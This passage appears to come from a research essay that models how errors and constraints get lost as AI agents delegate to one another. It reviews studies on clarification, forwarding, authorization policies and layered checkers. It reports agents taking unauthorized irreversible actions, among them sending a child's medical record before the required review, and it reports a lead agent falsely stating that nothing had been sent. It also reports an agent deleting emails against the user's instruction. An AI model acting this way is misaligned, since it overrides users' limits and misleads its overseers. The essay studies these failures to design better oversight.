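An objective has many parts, and the request may cover only some of them. Let $e_k$ be a vector with one entry for each part, and let the matrix $\Lambda$ contain the pulls:

$$e_{k+1} = (I-\Lambda)\,e_k + w_k,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Inherited error dies out from every starting point exactly when the *spectral radius* of $I-\Lambda$, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. If noise enters every part, this is also the condition for a bounded variance. When the parts don't affect each other, $\Lambda$ is diagonal and every part needs its own pull between 0 and 2.

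The manager's message has no delivery date. Suppose new staff start in six weeks and need the laptops by then. Each layer corrects the premium with a pull of 0.25 and adds 10 dollars of noise. Each layer also shifts the acceptable delivery date by about 3 days, and rereading the message does not correct the shift. The premium's standard deviation is 15 dollars at both layer 10 and layer 100, while the date's grows from 9.5 days to 30 days. An auditor who compared the order with the message would find nothing wrong with the date.

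Errors in the stated parts stay bounded only if those parts don't depend on the unstated ones. Suppose each layer also adds 1 dollar to the premium for each day by which its brief overstates the delivery's urgency, and subtracts 1 dollar for each day by which it understates it. The eigenvalues are still 0.75 and 1, but as the delivery date wanders, the premium now moves with it by about 4 dollars for each day of error. The premium's standard deviation is 30 dollars at layer 10 and 118 at layer 100, even though every layer still corrects the premium towards the source.

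Real agents may not let an unstated part of a request drift freely. If they fill it with the model's default, it stays there, which bounds the error but can leave it large. However, Wen and colleagues found that when they removed all the details, the distance in meaning between an agent's first and last search rose for all three agents. That distance measures how much an agent's searches shifted, not how far the agent strayed from what the user wanted.

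### Translating the request for a subtask

A deep layer rarely pursues the whole objective. The ordering agent may have to decide what "reliability matters more than price" implies for warranty length, a question the manager never considered. Working this out adds to the reading noise.

Translation can fail even when it seems trivial. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on lists of facts, such as the release years of five books. In one setup, a single agent searched the web itself; in another, an orchestrator had to delegate each item to a fresh agent that ran the same model and could search. For facts older than the models' training data, both setups averaged 0.77 accuracy. For newer facts, the single agent scored 0.75 and the delegating system 0.66. When the orchestrator could choose whether to delegate, the score was 0.64.

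Accuracy dropped partly because orchestrators added details of their own, which were often wrong for newer facts. To find the release year of the book *The Calamity Club*, one orchestrator asked for "the most notable film or short film" with that title. The drop doesn't measure translation noise alone, because some agents also failed to report that they could not open a page, and some orchestrators packed several items into one query. But all of this happened at a single handoff, in tasks that required little more than copying a title.

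If translation gets steadily harder as subtasks get narrower, re-anchoring may not bound the error. Suppose the variance of the reading error is 4 at layer 1 and grows in proportion to depth, with $\sigma^2 = 1$. A fixed pull of 0.39 then gives a standard deviation of 9.9 at layer 100, compared with 10 without any pull. If each layer uses its own best pull, which shrinks with depth, the standard deviation at layer 100 is about 4.4, but it still grows without limit as layers are added. The error is bounded only if the variance of the reading error stays below some fixed level.

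### Whether to pass on the whole request

The obvious way to help a deep layer translate is to give it the whole request. The agent that received the query about a film could not have noticed the mistake, but the full list of titles, all of them books, might have revealed it. Many designs nevertheless withhold the whole request. In *Hermes* (2026), a system for delegated reasoning, a subagent receives only its assigned task. *SearchSwarm* (2026), a research system, adds context that the main agent extracts for the task. Correct delegation then depends on how well the upper agent writes. *SemaClaw* (2026), a framework for personal agents, acknowledges this risk in its own design.

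One reason to withhold text is that it can distract the model. Models tend to perform worse as their input grows, an effect the company Chroma called context rot in 2025. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation, cites protecting an agent's decisions from excess context as a reason to isolate subagents.

*AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much context a main agent should pass to its subagents, using 50 general-assistant tasks. The reported average score was 86 when subagents received only an instruction, 84 when they inherited everything the main agent had seen, and 96 when the main agent selected the relevant parts. However, these averages don't match the paper's scores by difficulty level. The only split of the 50 tasks that fits the scores by level is 19, 27 and 4, which gives averages of 84, 84 and 92. On that count, subagents did equally well with the full context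 and with only an instruction, and they completed four more tasks when the main agent selected the context.

The experiment also tested the main agent's whole history, which is usually far longer than the original request. A three-sentence message from a manager is unlikely to distract anyone. Selecting context has its own weakness in a delegation chain, because the agent that selects the context also writes the brief. If that agent has misunderstood the manager, it may well leave out the sentence that would have exposed the mistake.

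The extra processing needed to give every layer the original request is a minor objection when the request is a short message, but a serious one when it includes a long conversation or large attachments. Confidentiality can matter even for a short request. An ordering agent that negotiates with suppliers could reveal that its client cares more about reliability than price, and the client would lose bargaining power.

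The hardest objection to answer seems to be that a layer that reads the original request may reinterpret its brief. A sourcing agent that reads "Find us forty laptops" might start negotiating when its job was only to compare suppliers. It might also undo legitimate decisions. If the purchasing agent has learned that the preferred brand is out of stock and briefs the sourcing agent accordingly, a sourcing agent that gives too much weight to the original message would discard that knowledge. The models above treat every difference between a brief and the source as error, which is wrong for such updates.

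A more careful brief avoids some of these problems. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends that every subagent prompt include the exact question, the permitted sources and tools, the criteria for success, and when to stop and report uncertainty. The last item matters most when a request has gaps, because it gives the subagent an alternative to guessing.

### Asking the requester

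An agent can't recover what the manager left out by comparing its work with the text of the request. If it asks about delivery and the manager answers, it can start correcting its work toward the date the manager gave. Asking the requester is the only correction considered here that draws on the objective itself. The answer may still be imperfect, since people sometimes don't know what they want until they see a result.

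Agents ask for clarification less often than they could. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave 1,000 questions to ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the task was to judge ambiguity, most of the models recognised an ambiguous question more than half the time, and many did so 60 to 80% of the time. But no model asked for clarification on more than about 5% of the ambiguous questions when the task was to answer them. Adding relevant passages lowered that rate further. If this carries over to delegation, a deep layer with more context might translate the request better but ask fewer questions about it.

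Newer models vary in how often they ask for clarification. When Wen and colleagues tested three agents on queries stripped of all important details, GPT-5.4 asked in 13 to 18% of runs and the other two in at most 2%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a report on a usage study by Anthropic, the coding agent Claude Code pauses to ask questions during complex tasks more often than people interrupt it. That comparison doesn't show whether it asks often enough or about the right things.

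In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) created gaps and contradictions in 300 programming and database tasks and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated person about them. With complete information, four frontier models of early 2026 solved 67 to 91% of the tasks within three attempts. When they had to decide for themselves what to ask, they solved 1 to 39%. The benchmark is strict by design, since an agent must resolve all three to five gaps in a task to pass.

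Many of these gaps became visible only during the work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it could inspect the database and 11% when it had only the task description. The agent that inspects the database is usually deep in the delegation chain, so the agent best placed to discover a gap is often the furthest from the person who can fill it.

By then the answer may also come too late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) supplied missing information at fixed points during agents' work. On short tool-use tasks, agents that never received missing information about the goal solved 40% of tasks in at least one of three attempts. Supplying it 10% of the way through raised this to 78%, but supplying it at 30% raised it to only 50%, and by 70% it made no difference. The samples were small, and on code repair the same kind of information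 still helped at 90% of the way through, where agents solved 71% of tasks with it and 46% without it. The abstract's claim that late clarification is worse than none therefore doesn't hold in general.

In a separate test where agents could choose to ask questions, GPT-5.2 did so in 52 of 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude halfway through. Late questions cause a particular problem in a delegation chain. Suppose the ordering agent discovers that the delivery date matters and asks the manager. The answer corrects the ordering agent, but the sourcing agent has already drawn up a shortlist without it, so someone has to pass the answer back to the sourcing agent.

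Instructions alone may not fix this. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They propose training that rewards a model for asking when a query is ambiguous and for asking questions whose answers make the correct result more likely. Trinh and colleagues also used training to improve a model's questions and its success rate.

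Who answers a question also matters. If the ordering agent asks the sourcing agent about delivery, the reply is based on the sourcing agent's brief and carries the error from that layer. *AESP* (2026), a protocol for spending by agents, avoids this for payment approvals by sending every subagent's review request to the human and forbidding a parent agent to approve it.

Direct access can overwhelm the manager, though. If one agent briefs five others and each of those briefs five more, one question from each agent makes 31 questions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, points out that asking for confirmation of every action can cancel the value of delegating. Unneeded questions can also add irrelevant material to an agent's context, and *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that this could offset the benefit of the extra information.

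Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several purchasing agents that share one manager. An agent can ask the manager or search past orders for a missing specification. Let $p$ be the probability that the records contain it and $\alpha$ the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After $j$ failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

$$\frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^j}{1-p+p\,(1-\alpha)^j}.$$

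If there is a 50% chance that the agent can find the answer itself, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it when it can be found, the next search's chance of success falls from 25% to 17% after one failure and 10% after two. At some point the agent should therefore stop searching and ask. An agent with other work may do better to ask earlier, because it can do that work while it waits. The order in which the manager should answer questions depends on all the questions waiting, so the agents can't settle it by each rating the urgency of its own. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that accounts for how pairs of tasks delay each other had an average cost 18 to 31% lower than three common rules for deciding when to ask.

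Wang and colleagues assume that whatever a search finds is correct. But last year's order, for example, may reflect a budget that no longer applies. If every agent takes its figure from the same outdated record, they share a misreading that re-anchoring to that record can't reveal, however often they do it.

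## Access to the original request

Re-anchoring requires the original request to reach the lower layers. The system can forward the manager's message to every layer, keep a task record that every layer reads, turn the message into a policy that software enforces from outside the chain, or attach signed permissions to the task as it moves down the chain. Forwarding and shared records can correct every brief. Policies and signed permissions mostly correct only the final action, because software checks tool calls against them but doesn't check the briefs that agents write to each other.

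### Four ways to deliver the source

With verbatim forwarding, the software appends the manager's message to each brief, so the ordering agent sees "Buy nothing before I approve" whatever the layers above wrote. This keeps every layer somewhat closer to the original request. How much closer depends on which text the agent follows when the message and the brief disagree.

Developers often let the agent that writes the brief decide what to forward. The orchestrator instructions in *MS-Eval* require every subagent prompt to be self-contained, and let subagents inherit their parent's tools and workspace permissions unless a configuration file overrides this. A subagent therefore gets the power to act by default, but receives the manager's limits on that power only if a model writes them into the prompt. In *SemaClaw*, the subagent also interprets the prompt in light of its own persona and context.

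A shared record holds the requirements in a file or database that agents consult before they brief others or act. *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses such a record when one model takes over a task from another. The software freezes a contract that lists the remaining work, and it lets the successor act only if its plan covers the whole list. The correctness guarantee is relative to this contract, so it extends to the original request only if the contract is complete. So if layer 1 writes the record, every other layer inherits layer 1's omissions.

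A saved record also helps an agent only if the agent reads it. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examines compaction, in which an agent running out of context replaces its history with a summary. The summaries kept information the agent could have reread from disk but dropped some rules that it could not reread. Saving the full history to a file did not consistently improve performance over ordinary summaries.

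*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* proposes a stricter record in which each rule has a version, a scope, an expiry date and a signature, and software checks every critical action against the current version. Such a record could include legitimate changes, such as the manager raising the budget halfway through. Forwarding only the first message would leave that change out.

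An external policy does not depend on the agents' cooperation. Software compiles the request into a policy once, stores it where no agent can edit it, and checks each tool call against it. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 primary sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that the tool call is the right place to decide whether an agent may act. They want every consequential action to trace back to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and remain open to challenge afterwards. They find few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions.

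The external policy does not change the briefs, and it enforces only requirements that can be written as tool permissions. It can hold the payment for forty laptops until the manager approves it, but the importance of reliability cannot be written as a permission. The sourcing agent may therefore shortlist the wrong laptops without breaking any of the policy's rules.

Signed mandates, which the payment protocol AP2 uses to authorise purchases, travel with the task. The signature shows that nobody altered the mandate after signing, but as Chen and colleagues point out, it does not show that the mandate captured what the user wanted.

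Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, describes a signed envelope that narrows at each handoff. If $S_i$ is what the agent at position $i$ may do, then

$$S_i = S_{i-1} \sqcap S_{\text{role}},$$

where $S_{\text{role}}$ is what an agent in that role may do. The operation $\sqcap$ keeps only the resources, action types and data classes that both sides permit, and it combines their lists of forbidden combinations. For example, an agent may be allowed to read confidential files and to send external email, but not to do both in one session. The infrastructure computes the narrowing, so an agent cannot widen its own authority or decide how much to pass on. The envelope restricts actions and does nothing to correct a brief.

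### MasDrift

MasDrift, a set of 600 tasks by Xu and colleagues, tests these ideas most directly. The tasks cover ordinary office work in finance, healthcare, law and five other fields, and none involves an attacker. An average of 3.2 actions per task require the user's approval, and 99% of these actions are irreversible.

The tasks ran under nine coordination conditions. One used a single agent. Three used networks of two, four or eight peers that could hand work to one another, and three used trees with one, two or three levels of supervisors. The other two repeated the four-peer network and the two-level tree with specialised roles. Five of the six model configurations used one model throughout: DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.7 Plus, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.6 Sol. In the sixth, GPT-5.6 Sol led and GPT-5.4 Nano did the rest of the work.

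Fixed rules determined whether an agent had carried out a reserved action. A language model judged whether the user's constraint was weakened or missing by the time it reached an acting agent. The table shows averages across the five single-model configurations with no defence applied.

| Arrangement | Tool calls per run | Tasks completed | Tasks with an unauthorized action | Runs with constraint loss |
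|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 6 | 85.1% | 0.4% | n/a |
| Eight peers | 10 | 85.7% | 0.6% | 9.9% |
| One supervisor level | 15 | 93.9% | 2.7% | 14.7% |
| Two supervisor levels | 33 | 98.1% | 11.7% | 10.4% |
| Three supervisor levels | 69 | 98.6% | 19.8% | 12.9% |

The rate of unauthorized actions averaged 0.7% across the peer networks. Trees completed more tasks than peer networks but took unauthorized actions far more often. The third level of supervisors raised the completion rate by half a percentage point and the rate of unauthorized actions by eight points.

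In one run, a constraint was lost during delegation. A user asked for a child's immunization record to be prepared for a school and said that nothing should leave the clinic until a nurse had reviewed the record. The lead agent restated this correctly, but the supervisor below it passed two workers an empty message. Both workers inferred the task from what they could see and sent the record to the school. In the other branch, which received the full instruction, the agents stopped at a draft and asked the user. In its final report, the lead agent wrongly stated that nothing had been sent.

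### Testing the accumulation models

If every handoff loses a constraint with the same probability, the loss rate must rise with the number of supervisor levels. Sol lost the constraint in 63.5% of runs with one supervisor level, which implies a loss rate of 95% with three, but the observed rate was 50.5%. DeepSeek lost it in 6.8% of runs with one level, which implies 19% with three, but the observed rate was 9.2%.

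The losses were also concentrated at the first handoff, which accounted for 88% of them across all multi-agent arrangements and 72% even with three levels of supervisors. If three successive handoffs had equal loss rates, each would have to lose the constraint 70% of the time for the first to account for 72% of losses, and almost no constraint would then have survived to the bottom.

The formula therefore needs a much higher loss rate for the first handoff than for the rest. A plausible reason is that the first handoff turns a person's request into a work order, while later ones mostly pass on parts of the existing work order. If so, comparing the first work order with the request would catch more losses than any later comparison.

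A loss rate that stays flat with depth is also not evidence of re-anchoring. The rate was flat in the undefended runs, where nothing checked actions against the request, because the later handoffs added little new loss. MasDrift has no comparable measurement for a graded preference such as the laptop premium, so equal noise per layer may still be a fair description of that case.

The location figures need some caution because three-quarters of the located losses come from the two configurations that Sol led. With DeepSeek throughout, 53% of losses came at the first handoff and 45% at the second. For Qwen, the paper locates 733 losses, although its reported loss rate implies only about 55. The Sol results also appear to cover 200 tasks per condition rather than 600, since every rate is a multiple of 0.5% and the token totals match 200 runs.

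### Why depth led to more violations

Xu and colleagues conclude that depth gives the loss of a constraint more chances to cause harm, because a deeper tree has more agents with tools below the point of loss. Results from a mixed team support this. In the four supervised arrangements, all-Sol teams lost the constraint in 46.5% of runs but acted without authorization in 1.0%. When Sol led and Nano worked below it, the loss rate was similar, at 50.9%, but the rate of unauthorized actions was 24.9%. Nano alone, in the same arrangements, rarely lost the constraint and acted without authorization in 9.4% of tasks. The low rate in all-Sol teams therefore hid the harm Sol did as lead, because Sol workers rarely acted without authorization even after the constraint was lost.

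Lost constraints explain a much smaller share of violations for the other four models. With three supervisor levels, these models took unauthorized actions in 24.5% of tasks on average, while the judge found a lost constraint in only 3.6%. Even if every lost constraint led to a violation, the judge marked the constraint as intact in at least 85% of the violating runs. The judge found 83% of lost constraints in validation against human labels, so the losses it missed are unlikely to explain the difference.

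Some of the rise comes from the number of tool calls. If each call carried the same independent risk at both depths, going from 15 calls to 69 would raise the rate from 2.7% to about 12%, but the observed rate was 19.8%. The wording of the prompts may explain some of the difference. Workers in the trees were told to finish their assignment "end-to-end" and to use all the relevant tools it implied, and supervisors had to consider every useful tool before finishing. The peers' prompts contained no such instructions, so comparing trees with peers also compares two sets of prompts.

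Xu and colleagues acknowledge that depth varied together with the number of handoffs and tool calls, and they attribute the effect to all of these combined. They ran each combination of task, model and arrangement only once, the tasks were synthetic and in English, and a single model judged all the constraint losses.

An agent that received the instruction "nothing before approval" and went ahead anyway needs a mechanism that blocks the action, because forwarding the original request would only repeat what it had already been told.

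### Two defences compared

Xu and colleagues tested two such mechanisms. In the first, called Source, a separate agent reads the user's request and the list of tools, then writes one rule per tool. Each rule gives a permitted scope and one of three stages: allowed now, allowed after approval, or never allowed. In the vendor-payment task, for example, agents may query the payment queue now but may issue a payment only after approval. Software then checks every call against these rules and allows it, asks for confirmation, or refuses it. If a rule is missing or malformed, the software asks for confirmation.

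In the second, called Chain, the same policy starts at the top and passes from agent to agent. At each handoff, a model that sees the subtask but not the original request proposes which permissions the next agent needs. Code prevents the model from widening any permissions. The table shows the results across the eight multi-agent arrangements.

| Configuration | Unauthorized: no defence | Unauthorized: Source | Unauthorized: Chain | Completed: no defence | Completed: Source | Completed: Chain |
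|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.5% | 5.1% | 0% | 94.0% | 94.7% | 87.5% |
| Qwen | 8.6% | 3.1% | 0% | 94.9% | 93.0% | 65.6% |
| Nano | 5.2% | 2.0% | 0% | 90.1% | 91.2% | 85.1% |
| Gemini | 7.2% | 5.2% | 0.2% | 84.5% | 80.4% | 73.1% |
| Sol | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0% | 94.7% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| Sol leading Nano | 12.5% | 2.0% | 0% | 94.2% | 89.7% | 57.9% |

Source reduced unauthorized actions in every configuration and lowered completion by 1.6 points overall. Chain removed almost all of them, but completion fell by as much as 36.3 points. With Qwen, Chain blocked 54.5% of the calls the task required.

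The violations that remained under Source mostly result from how the experiment handled confirmations. No user was present, so the software approved every one automatically. When Xu and colleagues replayed the same runs with every confirmation refused, unauthorized actions fell to 0.1% or less. Completion dropped by a further 5.8 points for Sol and by at most 1.1 points for the others, though the replay did not let agents make a new plan after a refusal. Source required confirmation on only 1 to 3% of calls, so a manager might well be able to read each request. If the manager approves without reading, the figures with automatic approval are more realistic.

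The formula for a lost requirement also explains why Chain blocks so much. No later agent may widen the policy, which keeps it safe but also means that a permission wrongly removed at one handoff never comes back. These mistakes accumulate across handoffs and block actions the task needs. A task with four required steps and three handoffs has twelve opportunities for such a mistake. If each has a 3% chance of happening, only 69% of these tasks could finish.

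The difficulty may come more from letting the delegating side guess what to keep than from carrying a policy down the chain. Muruaga's envelope is also passed down the chain and can only narrow, but fixed role definitions determine how it narrows. In 949 tests from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in an agent's data, the envelope lowered utility by 8.6 points in one setting and 13.9 in the other. These tasks differ too much from MasDrift's for a direct comparison, and a role defined too narrowly would cause the same problem.

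Source has a different weakness because every call depends on one agent's reading of the request. If that agent misreads it, the error affects the whole chain. This rarely happened on MasDrift, where Source intercepted at least 98% of attempted reserved actions and allowed at least 95% of required ones. But the limits in these tasks are explicit, which is often not true of real requests.

Source may also have corrected briefs. With Source in place, constraint loss fell from 44.7% to 1.1% for Sol and from 47.1% to 0.9% for Sol leading Nano. A mechanism that only checks tool calls could not reduce constraint loss this way. Xu and colleagues write that nothing about the handoffs changed, but they report in their appendix that they added policy text to the agents' prompts in the defended runs. That text probably reached the briefs too. If so, the experiment tested forwarding and an external policy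 together and does not show how much each contributed.

### Repairing the brief or stopping the action

Sun and colleagues separate the two effects more cleanly. They gave two executing agents each of 64 handoffs, most of which had reduced a missing approval to a caveat. Without repair, the agents recognised the block in 6.2% of cases and requested the forbidden action in 85.2%. After the researchers inserted the full constraint (that the action must stop, what is missing, who can supply it and what to do meanwhile), recognition rose to 99.2% and forbidden requests fell to 0%.

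Of the four parts, the explicit statement that the action must stop mattered most. Without it, recognition reached only 40.6%, and 7% of executors still requested the action. When any one of the other parts was left out instead, recognition stayed above 90% and no executor made a forbidden request. In a related test with newly written handoffs, adding only the missing prerequisite left forbidden requests at 73.4%, while adding only the stop label eliminated them. Writing "the manager has not yet approved this" in a brief may therefore do little good without adding "so do not order".

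The researchers then left the damaged handoffs alone and changed the executor's instructions. A mild instruction to check for visible authorization cut forbidden requests to 1.6%, and a stricter one cut them to 0%. The constraint was still weakened or lost in 95.3% of the handoffs. In the laptop example, the ordering agent would stop before paying, but it might pass the same defective brief to a delivery agent, which could book a truck for an order that nobody has approved. Repairing the brief would also protect the steps that later agents take.

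The drop from 85% to zero partly reflects the experimental design. The executors had instructions to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to treat caveats as obstacles. They also chose from a short list of actions. A real agent might question a weak brief more often or follow a strong one less reliably.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable result in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion and not to act until told. The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any session. After compaction, when the user only told it to continue, it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of these the summary had dropped the constraint. Restating the constraint in the user's next message reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13.

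So restating the user's rule directly to the agent prevented only a little over half of the sessions with deletions. In at least some sessions, the summary had changed the job from suggesting deletions to carrying them out, which conflicted with the restated rule. Sun and colleagues' repair removed most of this conflict by also updating the handoff's status fields and, where applicable, its recommended action. Forwarding a request alongside a misleading brief therefore seems to bring the agent only partway back to the original objective. Adding an instruction that the original request takes precedence might bring it closer, although neither experiment tested this.

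Wang and colleagues also found that summaries kept such constraints an average of 17% of the time across several compaction methods. They added an extractor that stores the constraints separately and appends them after each compaction. Retention rose above 90% in all three kinds of task tested, and agents complied with the constraint in 93 to 96% of cases. *Governance Decay* (2026) proposes a similar method, called constraint pinning, which exempts the constraints from compaction. Both studies concern one agent and its own summaries. The same approach could work in a delegation chain if the software attached the stored constraints to every brief.

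### Facts that the request does not contain

Some of the information a lower layer needs is not in the original request. In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) simulated bank staff who check new customers. A fact discovered during the conversation, such as a company's hidden owner, could oblige the bank to escalate the case. Li and Wang compared a single agent, a three-stage pipeline, and an orchestrator with subagents. They counted a fact as lost if its keywords appeared in none of the handoffs between the agent that found it and the agent that had to act on it.

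With Qwen2.5-32B, an older open-weights model, the pipeline lost 9 of 16 facts that had to cross two handoffs, and the orchestrator system lost 22 of 26. The single agent lost none because it made no handoffs. GPT-4.1 mini lost 1 of 30 in the pipeline and 1 of 18 with the orchestrator. The counts are small, and the two models handled only 8 of 596 cases fully correctly. Still, the difference between them suggests that the loss rate depends heavily on which model writes the handoffs.

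Every agent in these runs had the bank's full policy in its prompt, but this did not help an agent that never learned the fact that made a rule apply. Dropping a warning sign led the system to escalate too little, while dropping a fact that cleared the customer led it to escalate too much. A system that became more cautious after each handoff would correct the first error and worsen the second.

Restrictions can also apply to facts that agents learn during the task. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) tested 72 markers in 36 scenarios, including limits on who may hear a fact, warnings that it is unconfirmed and notes that someone shared it privately. Its main finding, Chen and colleagues report, is that handoff summaries keep the facts and drop the markers. In the laptop case, a supplier might give the sourcing agent a confidential quote. The manager's message doesn't mention that the quote is confidential,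 so an ordering agent that reads the message has no reason to keep the quote from a competitor.

Forwarding, a compiled policy and a signed mandate all fix their content when the task begins, so none of them would convey that the quote is confidential. A shared record could, if the sourcing agent writes it down. The difficulty is then in getting lower layers to report what they have found, rather than in reading the source.

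## Checks by higher layers

A higher layer can also correct a chain by inspecting the plan or result that a lower layer returns. Whether this bounds the delegation error depends on what the higher layer compares the plan or result with. If the sourcing agent compares it with the brief it wrote, it can catch only the ordering agent's misreading of that brief. It can't catch its own mistakes or the purchasing agent's, because the brief already contains them.

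Such a check only lowers the interpretation noise. If it halves the error that each layer adds, the variance at layer $k$ falls from $k\sigma^2$ to $k\sigma^2/4$, which still grows without limit. Now suppose the higher layer compares each plan with the original request and halves the whole error. After one layer the two checks do equally well, since both leave a standard deviation of half of one layer's noise. By layer 100 the check against the brief leaves 5 times one layer's noise, while the check against the request never leaves more than 0.58 times. (The second check is a pull of 0.5, applied after the layer has added its own error.)

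Even a good verifier can't make up for a bad standard. *Grading the Graders* (2026) traced every verification failure it catalogued to what the verifier was given to check against, not to the verifier's judgment. One verifier got all 42 of its test cases right, but the model it was meant to check had given it the wrong subproblems. In *VReAct* (2026), an agent design, each verifier inspects work at exactly one level of specification. That should help locate a fault, but it bounds the accumulated error only if one of those levels is the original request.

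### Detection and repair

Suppose a higher layer compares every plan with the request. It notices a deviation with probability $q$, and the repair succeeds with probability $s$. If a successful repair makes the layer start again from the source, the chain has random resets at a rate of

$$p = qs$$

per layer. If the higher layer inspects only half of the plans, the rate halves.

With $q = 0.6$ and $s = 0.8$, the reset rate is 0.48. By the earlier formula for random resets, 10 dollars of noise per layer then gives a typical error of 14 dollars, or 20 dollars if each layer amplifies inherited error by 1.2. If the checker notices the same share of deviations but repairs succeed only half the time, the reset rate falls to 0.30. The typical error then settles at 18 dollars without amplification, but it no longer settles with amplification, which requires a reset rate above 0.31.

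Repair may well be the weaker step in practice. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 31% of the runs, an agent or tool flagged a deviation, but no response removed it. In 72%, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. The sample excludes runs that a check rescued, so these figures don't show that $s$ is zero. They also rely on annotation by a language model.

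The same study suggests why repairs fail. Returning the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs, but in 56 runs the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Similarly, a higher layer that rejects a plan and resends the same defective brief will probably get the same plan back.

A check can also raise false alarms. Suppose 3% of plans violate a requirement, and the checker flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest. Only about one alarm in five is then correct, and whoever handles the alarms may stop taking them seriously, which lowers $s$. If a false alarm makes a layer repeat its work, that layer takes longer. If it stops the task, a 5% false-alarm rate at each layer prevents 23% of faultless five-layer chains from finishing. Some alarms will flag legitimate changes, and undoing those changes makes the plan worse.

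Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calculates how much work a corrector has to review. If the agents get a fraction $u$ of outputs right, the target is $t$, and the corrector fixes a fraction $c$ of the errors it reviews, the share under review must be at least

$$\frac{t-u}{(1-u)\,c}.$$

For $u = 0.55$, $t = 0.80$ and $c = 0.65$, the required review rate is about 85%. Raising the target $t$ to 0.85 would require a rate above 100%, so this corrector could not reach it even by reviewing everything.

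Correction also hides how unreliable the agents are, an effect Azevedo calls masking. In one of his examples, agents succeed 67% of the time and a corrector fixes 70% of their errors, so 90% of the delivered work is right. A company that looked only at delivered work might conclude that the agents no longer needed the corrector. In a chain, each layer also benefits from the corrected work of the layers above, and in his model the masking gets stronger with depth. A tester who wants to estimate $\sigma$ or the amplification factor therefore has to measure the plans before anyone corrects them. Azevedo's results come from theory and simulation.

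### Errors too small to notice

So far $q$ has been the same for every error, but large errors are easier to notice. Suppose the higher layer resets the premium whenever it is more than 50 dollars off and accepts it otherwise. Smaller errors go uncorrected, so the error follows the random walk until it crosses the threshold. With 10 dollars of noise per layer, crossing it takes about 31 layers on average, and the typical error in a long chain is about 22 dollars.

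This error is strictly bounded, since no plan that passes is off by more than 50 dollars. But clearer briefs would hardly reduce it. Halving the noise lowers the typical error in a long chain only from 22 to 21 dollars, because the error still wanders across the same range, but more slowly, taking about 110 layers to cross it. Halving the threshold cuts the typical error roughly in half.

If the higher layer applied the same threshold to the difference between a plan and its brief, it would almost never object, because a single misreading of 50 dollars is five standard deviations of one layer's noise. Each layer would pass its inspection, and the chain's error would again follow a random walk.

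### Checkers that miss the same errors

The reset rate is also based on the assumption that a checker that misses an error at one layer has an independent chance of catching it at the next. If the checker tends to overlook that kind of error, later checks are less likely to catch it.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) calculates how correlated verdicts affect a series of checks, where an answer passes only if every check accepts it. In its example, half of the answers are wrong at first, and each check catches 70% of wrong answers on average. If the checks were independent, 0.24% of the answers that passed five checks would be wrong. If the verdicts on a wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3, 4.7% are wrong after five checks and 1.8% after ten. Later checks help less in this case because the errors that survive the first checks are mostly ones that such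 checkers are bad at noticing.

If the checkers never notice some errors, adding checks can't reduce the failure rate below a certain level. In the same example, if every check missed the same 5% of wrong answers, at least 4.8% of the accepted answers would be wrong, however many checks the designer added. Han tested his formulas only on synthetic data.

A blind spot is worse in a delegation chain, because new errors enter at every layer. Suppose a fraction $b$ of the variance that each layer adds is of a kind the checker never notices. That part accumulates while the checker keeps correcting the rest, so the variance approaches

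$$b\,k\,\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-b)\,\sigma^2}{p}.$$

The first term grows without limit as layers are added. With $b = 0.05$, a reset rate of 0.48 and 10 dollars of noise, the typical error is 16 dollars at layer 10 and 26 dollars at layer 100. The unnoticed part of the error keeps accumulating because no layer corrects it, as with the delivery date that the manager's message left out.

Checkers built from the same model as the agents are likely to miss the same errors, much as layers can share a misreading of the request. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) warns that supervising models can inherit the biases of the agents they monitor, so both may fail together. Han cites Tsui's test of 14 open models, which missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors but caught the same errors when someone else presented them. Han recommends a checker from a different model family, or one that uses other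 evidence, over more checks of the same kind.

False rejections can make extra checks harmful. Han gives an example in which the average check accepts 67% of correct answers and only 30% of wrong ones, so the first check helps. But some wrong answers pass almost every time, while few correct ones do. As more checks are added, wrong answers make up a growing share of the answers that pass them all.

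### Requirements as quotations and testable conditions

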